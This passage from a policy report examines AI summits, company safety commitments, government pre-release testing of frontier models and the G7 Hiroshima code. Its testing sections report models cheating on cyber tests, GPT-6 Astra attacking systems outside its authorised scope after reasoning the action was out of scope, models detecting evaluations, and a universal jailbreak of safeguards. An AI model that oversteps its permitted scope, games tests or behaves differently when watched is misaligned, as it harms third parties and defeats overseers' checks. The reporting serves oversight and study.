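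Light obligations only partly explain why countries sign. Countries signed the New Delhi text, which imposed no duties, and perhaps China stayed out of the Seoul thresholds because they required more. But the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, which also imposed no duties. The Trump administration objected to the direction of the text, and the change of president had altered American policy more than any change in wording had.

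The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced it in New Delhi and said it would focus on international law and building commonly accepted global rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), published in August, sets out a broader plan with two priorities, using AI for prosperity and ensuring "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The government's delegate for the summit is Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025. The United Arab Emirates is to host the following summit in 2028.

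### What companies promised in Seoul

The most specific promises in the summit series came from companies. On 21 May 2024, sixteen developers accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu. Four more joined later. The British government added names to its list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened (UK government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

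According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. "In the extreme", a company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not reduce the risk enough. Companies could change their approach if they published their reasons.

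This is stricter than anything governments asked of themselves, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. A company need not publish sensitive commercial information if the damage would outweigh the benefit to society. The commitments define frontier AI much as the Bletchley Declaration does, but leave out narrow systems. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI scientist, welcomed the commitments but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them, Tech Monitor reported.

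### Whether they kept their promises

Publishing a framework is the easiest promise to check. Twelve of the twenty signatories had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). None of the three Chinese signatories was among the twelve, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes, but neither was Mistral AI. Just after the deadline, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta and xAI, had missed at least one component of the full promise, according to its press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). That test is strict, since a company could fail it and still have published a useful framework.

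*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of what the frameworks contain. The team, from the non-profit SaferAI, drew up 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each of the twelve frameworks on every criterion. A framework got 0% if it did not mention a practice, 25% if it partly addressed it, and 100% if it met the highest standard. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). One researcher first assessed each criterion, and two others reviewed all the scores.

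| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft | 18% |
| Amazon | 18% |
| xAI | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The median score is 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 51% if it copied the best practice that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion, so companies could improve a great deal by using methods their competitors already use.

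A score of 18% measures how closely a company's framework matches an ideal that older industries took decades to reach, not how many of its promises the company kept. The Seoul commitments do not require most of what the criteria describe. Because the researchers scored only what the frameworks contain, a careful company that publishes little scores lower than a careless one that writes well. The ranking also depends on the method. Meta ranked just above Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, which assessed more than the frameworks, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

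Two of the findings bear directly on the Seoul text. The companies had promised thresholds clear enough to tell when a model crossed one, but every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without anything to measure. The companies had also promised to give reasons for changing their approach, but the researchers found that some had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification. For example, xAI removed the specific capability thresholds in its draft from the final version in August 2025. A month earlier, it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber-attack tests.

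The best-known dispute over the Seoul commitments began in March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. Google published a six-page card three weeks later. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI that called the delay a breach of the commitments, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's state institute, had examined the model.

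The lawmakers' complaint about the delay was weak, because the commitments set no deadline for reporting on a new model. Their complaint about outside testing was stronger, because signatories had promised to explain how governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models, "if at all". In April Google had not explained this, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). Google named the British institute on the day the letter came out, so the publicity may have had some effect.

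OpenAI used the definition to defend publishing no safety report for GPT-4.1. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did better on many tests. The argument is consistent with the Seoul text, which covers only models that match the most advanced ones. But it also means a developer can release a widely used model without a report whenever it already sells a stronger one.

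In a more recent assessment, published in July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reported that companies were retreating from safety pledges. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly from public documents, and found them weakest on preventing existential risks. Five companies also answered the institute's questions. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although Mistral and xAI had signed the Seoul commitments. The grades cover much more than those commitments, so they are better evidence of the industry's direction than of a breach by any one company.

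### The International AI Safety Report

All the countries at Bletchley also welcomed a British plan for a "State of the Science" report, and Britain commissioned Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, to chair it. The report, now called the International AI Safety Report, has continued even though several governments have lost interest.

About 100 independent experts contribute to the International AI Safety Report. Countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate members of an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the chair and the writers decide what goes in. By contrast, governments approve the summary line by line at the climate panel that Sunak took as his model. The AI report can therefore appear faster and include unwelcome findings, but no government has committed to accepting them. The United States backed the first full edition but not the second.

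The International AI Safety Report came out in an interim version before the Seoul summit in May 2024. The first full report followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, just before the New Delhi summit. Two short updates came out between them, in October and November 2025, because a yearly report was considered too slow for the subject.

A central idea of the 2026 edition is the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose rules that turn out to be useless or harmful, but if they wait for firm evidence, the damage may come first. Better testing would ease the dilemma, but the report finds that a model's test results before release do not reliably predict how it will behave in use. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, so dangerous capabilities are easier to miss. The report does not recommend particular policies, but it advises against relying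 on any single safeguard. It also notes that most risk management by developers is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make parts of it law.

### Whether the summits have lost their purpose

Governments met at Bletchley to deal with catastrophic risks, but by the New Delhi summit they had stopped mentioning them. They never produced the thresholds they had planned in Seoul. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI* observes that each summit has reflected the character of its host. A forum that changes its subject with every host is unlikely to finish a long negotiation.

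Defenders of the summits can point to the scientific report, which has appeared in two full editions, and to the network of state bodies that research AI safety. In Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the EU stated their ambition to build such a network, and it now exists. The deadline for the companies also seems to have prompted some of them to publish safety policies. Several leading developers had done so before Seoul, but Amazon, Meta and Microsoft released theirs in the days before the Paris summit.

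Lawmakers have since built on those frameworks, giving the voluntary promise made in Seoul some legal force in places where many of the companies do business. Stelling and colleagues describe two examples, one from the EU and one from California. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give regulators a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million if they violate it, though it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

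The report, the institutes and the laws have survived because one government, or a group of willing governments, could keep each of them going without the consent of the rest. The summits failed to deliver the thresholds, which required governments to agree with each other. At least until the Geneva summit, they no longer serve as a place to negotiate common limits on frontier AI.

### The summits on the six design features

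| Design feature | Bletchley and its successors |
|---|---|
| Membership | 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley, and New Zealand since 2024. Each later summit has its own list. |
| Legal force | None, for governments or companies. |
| Object covered | Frontier AI at Bletchley, defined by comparison with the best models; AI in general by New Delhi. |
| Checking | Nobody checks governments. Outside researchers grade the companies from what they publish. |
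| Consequences of a breach | Bad publicity. Fines are possible only where a national or regional law applies. |
| Revision | Governments write a new text at each summit and leave the old ones as they are. |

Revision is the only area where the summits easily outdo the nuclear system. No amendment to the NPT has ever passed, while the AI summits produced new texts in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The new texts did not replace the earlier ones, though, and the United States, China and Britain have never withdrawn from the Bletchley Declaration, so they are still on record as believing that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm.

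## Government testing of frontier models

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit, ten countries, the EU and leading Western AI companies met without China to discuss who should test new models. They agreed that governments should help test models before and after their release. Britain and the United States each set up an institute to do this, and the British one has since tested several of the most capable models before their release. Neither institute can stop a developer from releasing a model.

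### What the governments planned

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is the chair's record of a meeting at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The countries that took part were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. The companies that took part included Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

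The participants thought tests should be "conducted before and after those models are deployed" and should look for capabilities that threaten national security, public safety or society. The governments were more cautious about their own commitments. They "plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest in public sector capability for testing" and "will plan to collaborate" with one another, which does not oblige any of them to test a model.

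Under the text, developers accept responsibility for their own safety testing, but they do not promise to give their models to anyone else. Governments "recognise their increasing role" in seeing that outsiders evaluate the models developed in their own countries. For most frontier models, this role falls to the United States. Other countries where people will use a model would receive the results if governments could share them safely.

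Britain made the firmest commitment. It launched its AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), and wanted its tests ready for the models due in 2024. In a progress report on 5 February 2024, three months after the summit, AISI said it had begun testing models before their release.

### How an institute tests a model

Testing starts with a voluntary agreement between the institute and the developer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company as one of the first to sign such agreements with both the British institute and its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

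The developer then gives the testers access to the model, usually while keeping the weights on its own servers. For tests of dangerous abilities, the institute often wants a version without the normal safeguards. Companies run classifiers, separate programs that detect and block harmful requests, and tests with these on would mostly measure the classifiers. In one British test that OpenAI has described, AISI switched off the cyber classifiers to test the underlying model. Access differs between companies. In one series of tests, AISI could read the full reasoning that Anthropic's models wrote before acting, but not the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.

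The testers then give the model tasks. A short cyber task might be to find a piece of text hidden in a vulnerable program. A longer one takes place in a "range", a simulated computer network on which the model can attempt a whole attack. The testers repeat each task because a model rarely does the same thing twice. They also limit the number of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, so that an attempt cannot go on forever.

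Someone also has to read what the model did, because it may have got a good score by cheating. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time in its cyber tests. AISI defines cheating as completing a task through an action that was outside the permitted scope or explicitly forbidden. It also reported that agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs of one of its own evaluations.

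The institute reports its findings to the developer, which may fix the problem. In 2025 CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and continued testing after the release. It found two previously unknown security flaws. By combining them with a way of misleading the agent, the testers took control in about half of their attempts. This was a success for voluntary cooperation, as OpenAI says, but people were already using the product when CAISI found the flaws.

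The public sees only part of this testing. AISI publishes many of its results on its website, and developers describe outside tests in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany a new model. AISI can warn people about a danger without explaining how to reproduce it, but readers then have to trust its summary.

### A simulated attack on a company

AISI built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. No model had completed it before April 2026.

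AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports on ten attempts at the range by a new Anthropic model, each limited to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview finished the range in three attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers there, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial machines.

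With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%, at the usual 95% confidence level. But an attacker can try again. If the true rate is 30%, five independent attempts that nobody notices will produce at least one success 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵).

The lack of realistic defenses limits this result more than the small sample does. The test range had no active defenders and little of the security software that a real company might use, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

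In May, AISI tested a later version of the same model and reported that it finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the increase from 3 in 10 could be luck, but the later version also finished "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts, which makes a real improvement more likely. A test result can go out of date even when the developer has not announced a new model.

AISI published the April result and advised organisations to install updates, control access and keep logs. It had no power over Anthropic but did not need any, because the company had already decided against a general release. A few weeks later, OpenAI did release a version of GPT-5.5 to the public, relying on safeguards to block dangerous requests. GPT-5.5 also finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

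AISI had also tested those safeguards. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI's experts needed six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting round the safeguards that works for many different requests. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own tests of the final version confirmed this. AISI could not properly verify the final version, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the release was safe.

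### GPT-6 Astra before its release

AISI tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would follow instructions, as well as what it could do. The institute gave the model a security task with a defined scope, in a fully simulated environment with the cyber classifiers turned off, and counted how often it carried out a complete attack on software suppliers outside that scope.

| Model | Share of runs with a complete attack outside the scope |
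|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0%, in a smaller set of tests |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

After AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked others, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The model often asked for permission first, and it sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval. A human contractor might have read the reply the same way, which makes some of these runs harder to judge. But in some cases Astra wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In others, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, it reasoned that an action was out of scope and went ahead anyway.

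AISI says the test's main weakness is that Astra may have detected that its environment was simulated. Signs of a simulation could make a model more or less likely to overstep its limits. AISI concluded only that Astra might attempt the same actions in a real environment.

OpenAI's own tests suggested the opposite. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results can be correct, because most coding tasks give a model little reason to attack anyone, while AISI drew on earlier incidents to find situations in which a model might misbehave. A company that relied only on tests like OpenAI's would have missed what AISI found, which is a good argument for having outside testers.

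AISI suggested isolating and monitoring Astra in addition to using OpenAI's standard safeguards, and warned that isolation and monitoring could become less reliable as models improve. AISI had no say in the release. OpenAI rated Astra's cyber abilities "Critical", the level at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI chose the safeguards and released the model on 3 September 2026. AISI published its results on 28 September. That autumn, OpenAI decided on its own, after internal tests, to cancel the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

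### A harder range

AISI had meanwhile spent five months on a tougher range, "Zero Energy", without the deliberate weaknesses of its earlier ones. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December it announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," said Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive. The fastest attempt took five hours, while the median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

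Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reservations about the test: model safeguards were off, no human team was defending the network, one important Windows protection did not work in the simulation, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the range still separated the newest models from one that had been among the best a few months before.

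The British government again responded by advising the possible victims. The National Cyber Security Centre called the test result a significant step up and told organisations to reassess their risks, but cautioned that the test did not prove that AI could break into any well-defended company. In all these cases, the government could tell people to protect themselves, but it could not tell the developer what to do.

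### New names and narrower mandates

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on crime and national security and not to address bias or free speech. The institute kept its abbreviation and most of its work.

In the United States, the Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute inside NIST, the federal standards agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's point of contact for voluntary testing. The administration also asked CAISI to assess foreign AI systems and to help protect American companies from what it considered needless regulation abroad. That last task makes CAISI less likely to argue for international limits, whatever the results of its tests.

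The two bodies had agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and by the end of that year they had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They continued to work together after they were renamed. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it less capable in cyber tasks than the leading closed American models.

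The institutes did not need Moonshot's permission to test Kimi K3, since its weights are public. Institutes can test open-weight models from countries with which they have no agreement, but only once everyone else has the models too. They also have little time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model with similar abilities. AISI found in 2026 that two other Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

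China's nearest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions presented in Paris in February 2025. It brings together universities, state research bodies and laboratories, and represents them abroad. It resembles a federation of existing institutions more than a state laboratory like AISI, and it does not belong to the other institutes' network.

### Comparing results between countries

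That network started in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its first members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It has since dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes its work fairly well, since the members mostly discuss measurement. They met again in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on common methods.

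The institutes have also tested models jointly. In the first exercise, in 2024, they tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, and found that small differences in method could change the results. In an exercise published in July 2025, they tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for fraud, cyber-attacks and leaks of sensitive information. Agents are even harder to compare because their scores depend partly on the software around the model and on how long it is allowed to work.

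The token limit can greatly affect a test's result. In AISI's work on "The Last Ones", Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached 100 million tokens, while the oldest models in the comparison had a limit of 10 million. Two institutes that tested the same model with those two limits could honestly report different abilities, and a government that wanted to permit a release could cite the lower figure. AI testers still have no common unit comparable to the kilogram, which nuclear inspectors use to measure nuclear material.

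Governments would therefore need common testing methods before they could set a common limit. Those methods would not be enough, because governments would still have to agree on what score is too high. They planned to settle that question after the Seoul summit but then dropped it.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 President Macron brought together about 50 participants, in Paris and by video, to discuss the safety of advanced AI. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the resulting declaration for governments and companies, opens with the view that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

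The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering misuse for cyber-attacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as loss of control. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. If they do this, outsiders could compare results that institutes now publish in different forms.

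The full text in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) is less definite about warnings. The signatories commit to sharing information about serious incidents, but on new arrangements they see value only in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

Developers commit to disclosing their models' abilities, limitations and known risks. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so a company can still decide that a test is inappropriate. They also promise mechanisms to shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. The 2023 statement dealt with testing but did not mention shutdowns. The shutdown promise cannot apply to copies of open-weight models on other people's computers, and several signatories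 publish such models.

Accounts differ on who signed. The Dutch government lists nine countries: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six, omitting Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The Dutch list deserves more weight because it comes from a signatory and accompanies the text. It also names nine companies, including Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Stanciuc adds a tenth, Japan's Sakana AI.

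The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but the United States did not sign the declaration. Representatives of the UN and the OECD also attended, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. China, Google and Meta have not signed it either, but it remains open to new signatories.

Of the ten countries behind the 2023 testing statement, only Britain, Canada, France and Japan signed the Paris Call, according to the Dutch list of signatories. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, did not sign, but Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did. The Paris Call can therefore influence some American companies directly, but it gives no American agency a reason to check on them.

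CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French presidency's communiqué mentions neither a timetable nor sanctions. The full declaration has neither. Its commitment to strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise could matter more, but that depends on what those authorities require. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the meeting that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models.

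### Whether voluntary access is enough

Voluntary testing started quickly. AISI was testing unreleased models within three months, when a parliament would still have been debating the definitions in a law. Companies have also given the institutes things they might have fought in court to withhold, such as versions of models without safeguards. They may speak more openly to testers who cannot fine them. The institutes have built up expertise too. AISI's results on Astra contradicted the impression from the developer's own tests, and CAISI found flaws that OpenAI had missed.

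A developer can refuse access, or grant it late and for only part of the system. The companies with the weakest safeguards have the most reason to do so. Developers can also choose which governments get access. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to American organisations and AISI. Transformer reported that central banks and intelligence agencies elsewhere worried that this put them at a disadvantage. In 2023 governments planned to share results with the countries where people would use a model, but that plan does not help a country that wants to examine the model for itself.

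An institute that depends on a company's goodwill might also hesitate to embarrass the company. AISI did publish the unfavorable Astra results, but outsiders cannot know what it has left out.

Companies have some reason to cooperate with AISI, because refusing to let it test a model would now attract publicity. Publicity does less to solve the problem that arose with GPT-5.5, when the company cooperated but the institute still could not verify the final safeguards. Transformer's Shakeel Hashim argues that no developer should decide alone whether such a model is safe to release. A government could partly address this by requiring developers to give testers the final version and enough time to examine it. This would be a much smaller step than an international licence, but it would need a national law, and for most frontier models that law would have to be American.

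### Government testing on the six design features

| Design feature | Government testing |
|---|---|
| Membership | Ten countries and the EU backed the 2023 statement. The institutes' network is of similar size, and China is in neither. |
| Legal force | None for the international texts. Access rests on voluntary agreements with developers. |
| Object covered | Models that a developer agrees to submit, and any model with public weights. |
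| Checking | State testers examine models, but may not see the final version or its safeguards. |
| Consequences of a breach | The institute can warn the developer and the public. The developer decides on the release. |
| Revision | Institutes can change their tests at any time, without asking other countries. |

AISI had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, roughly half of what the IAEA spends on safeguards. The American institute started with much less, up to $10 million for 2024. Most of the expense is in designing the tests. AISI took five months to build the "Zero Energy" range, which GPT-6.2 Astra solved on its first try, and a typical successful run by the model cost $168.

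## The G7 Hiroshima code of conduct

The Hiroshima code of conduct lists eleven actions that the G7 asks developers of advanced AI to take. Like the promises companies made in Seoul, the code is voluntary, but governments wrote it. Companies can publish reports on how they follow it, and 60 reports were online by November 2026.

### From May to December 2023

The G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, and their digital ministers carried out most of it. The ministers began with a report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. On 30 October the leaders issued two texts for developers, a set of guiding principles and the code. The principles are eleven short headings, which the code repeats almost word for word and explains in a few paragraphs each.

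On 1 December the ministers combined these texts into a "Comprehensive Policy Framework", which consists of the OECD report, the guiding principles, the code, and joint projects on problems such as disinformation (G7, 2023). The ministers also extended the principles to everyone who deploys or uses advanced AI and added a twelfth, which asks them to improve their own digital literacy and, where appropriate, other people's. The leaders adopted a statement on the framework on 6 December, as Digital Policy Alert records.

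The ministers said this speed showed that "democracies can act quickly". However, the code builds on commitments that American developers, including Inflection AI, had made at the White House in July, as Inflection's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* points out.

### What the code asks of a company

| What the company should do | Actions in the code |
|---|---|
| Find and reduce risks | Test systems before release (1); watch for weaknesses and misuse afterwards (2) |
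| Tell other people | Publish what systems can and cannot do (3); share information on incidents (4); disclose risk policies (5); help users recognise AI-generated content (7) |
| Protect systems and data | Secure model weights and servers (6); protect personal data and intellectual property (11) |
| Contribute to wider goals | Fund safety research (8); work on problems such as climate and health (9); help write technical standards (10) |

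The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* describes itself as voluntary guidance for companies to follow while governments work on "more enduring and/or detailed" rules. Its strictest provision is that companies should not develop or deploy systems in ways that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but the code does not define when a risk is substantial.

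Under Action 1, companies should take "appropriate measures" to identify, evaluate and reduce risks. They should use internal and independent testers at several points, especially before release. The code lists seven kinds of risk, including help with biological weapons, cyber-attacks and models that copy themselves, but companies need only give them attention "as appropriate". Each company therefore chooses the tests and the testers, and decides which results should stop a release. A firm that hired one consultant for a week and a firm that spent six months testing with a state institute could both say they had followed Action 1.

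Action 4 is even less specific. Companies should "work towards" sharing information and reporting incidents, again "as appropriate", while protecting intellectual property. The code doesn't define an incident, set a deadline or name an office to receive reports. If someone stole a model's weights, the developer could tell a few other companies a year later and still claim to be working towards responsible reporting.

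### Reporting to the OECD

In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor how companies apply the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and opened it to companies in February 2025, fifteen months after the code came out.

The first version had 39 questions in seven sections. Most took a written answer of any length, for example on how a company tests whether a model is ready to leave development. A shorter, more structured version followed in May 2026. According to the OECD (2026), it has different questions for companies that build models, companies that build applications on them and companies that only use them. It also covers AI agents.

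On 19 November 2026, the OECD's list contained 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the first round, and Canada's Cohere joined in 2026. Many of the other participants are not frontier developers, including the Paris transport operator RATP and a South Korean preparatory school. French organisations filed no reports in 2025 and ten in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of the new version. British and Italian organisations have filed none, although both countries helped write the code.

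Meta and xAI have neither filed a report nor pledged to file one. Mistral AI pledged in May 2026 to file a report but had not done so by 19 November. Amazon made the same pledge, but by that date its only report was more than a year old, and the OECD asks for a new one every twelve months. Chinese developers cannot take part because the framework is open only to organisations from OECD countries, Global Partnership on AI members and countries that have adopted the OECD's AI recommendation.

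*News & Updates*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, calls the reporting framework a mechanism for "checking the status of compliance" with the code. But according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check only that an organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. They do not assess whether the answers are true. The OECD may remove an organisation whose conduct does not match its report, but someone outside the OECD would have to discover the mismatch.

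### What OpenAI's report reveals about testing

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers eight questions on identifying and evaluating risks, which correspond roughly to Action 1, and these answers are among the more informative ones. OpenAI says that a model rated "High" for a dangerous capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needs them before development continues. It also says that before launching GPT-4o, it worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave. They spoke 45 languages between them and had access to versions of the model for several months. OpenAI names the American and British state institutes and two independent laboratories, METR and Apollo, as outside testers.

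The answers show a customer or regulator that OpenAI has a process and roughly who takes part in it. OpenAI does not say what the red-teamers found, how often the safeguards failed or whether a test ever delayed a release. Its whole answer to the question of whether it uses incident reports to identify risks is "yes". It describes some risks as "acceptable" without saying where the limit lies.

OpenAI also wrote the linked system cards, which contain many test results, so readers who want an independent check need the outside testers' own publications, where these exist.

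On 14 April 2025, the day before it filed its report, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, although Action 3 asks for a transparency report on "all new significant releases". The filing also leaves this out. Its testing answers discuss two older models, GPT-4o and o1, but not GPT-4.1.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) contains much less. For seven of the same eight questions, it only refers readers to sections of the company's Transparency Hub, and its answer to the eighth is "yes". Anthropic may well disclose as much as OpenAI does, but it can change its website at any time. The hub's *Voluntary Commitments* section now discusses compliance with California's SB 53, which became law five months after Anthropic filed the report. Readers who follow the reference today may not find what Anthropic was describing in April 2025.

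### What studies of the first reports found

The most thorough independent study is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. It draws on the first 24 reports, a survey of 110 people who work on AI, and interviews with some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models, so readers often can't compare two companies.

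Bogen and colleagues found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not separate what they already did from what they planned to do. The study attributes this partly to the questions, many of which asked whether a company did something but not how. It also found that developers under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than others, though they had the resources to give more. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the study's ten authors has since joined Amazon, but these ties do not seem to have softened the criticism.

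The OECD was more positive. Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed the first 20 reports in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, and in announcing the study the OECD (2025) said that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more secure. The reports can't establish that, since nobody had checked them, but they are better evidence of which practices companies consider respectable enough to mention.

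Comparable answers would make the reports more useful, but companies have reasons to resist them. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed eleven participating organisations, and the researchers' proposal to score or rank the reports met with objections. Participants also told the OECD that publishing even a modest report should be celebrated, not punished, according to its paper *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. They have a point, because a harsh ranking would penalise the firms that reported and spare Meta and xAI, which did not.

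### The Friends Group

Countries outside the G7 can support the process by joining the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which Japan launched in May 2024. It started with 49 countries and regions and had 66 by March 2026. Companies and international organisations have their own Partners' Community, with 38 members by the same date.

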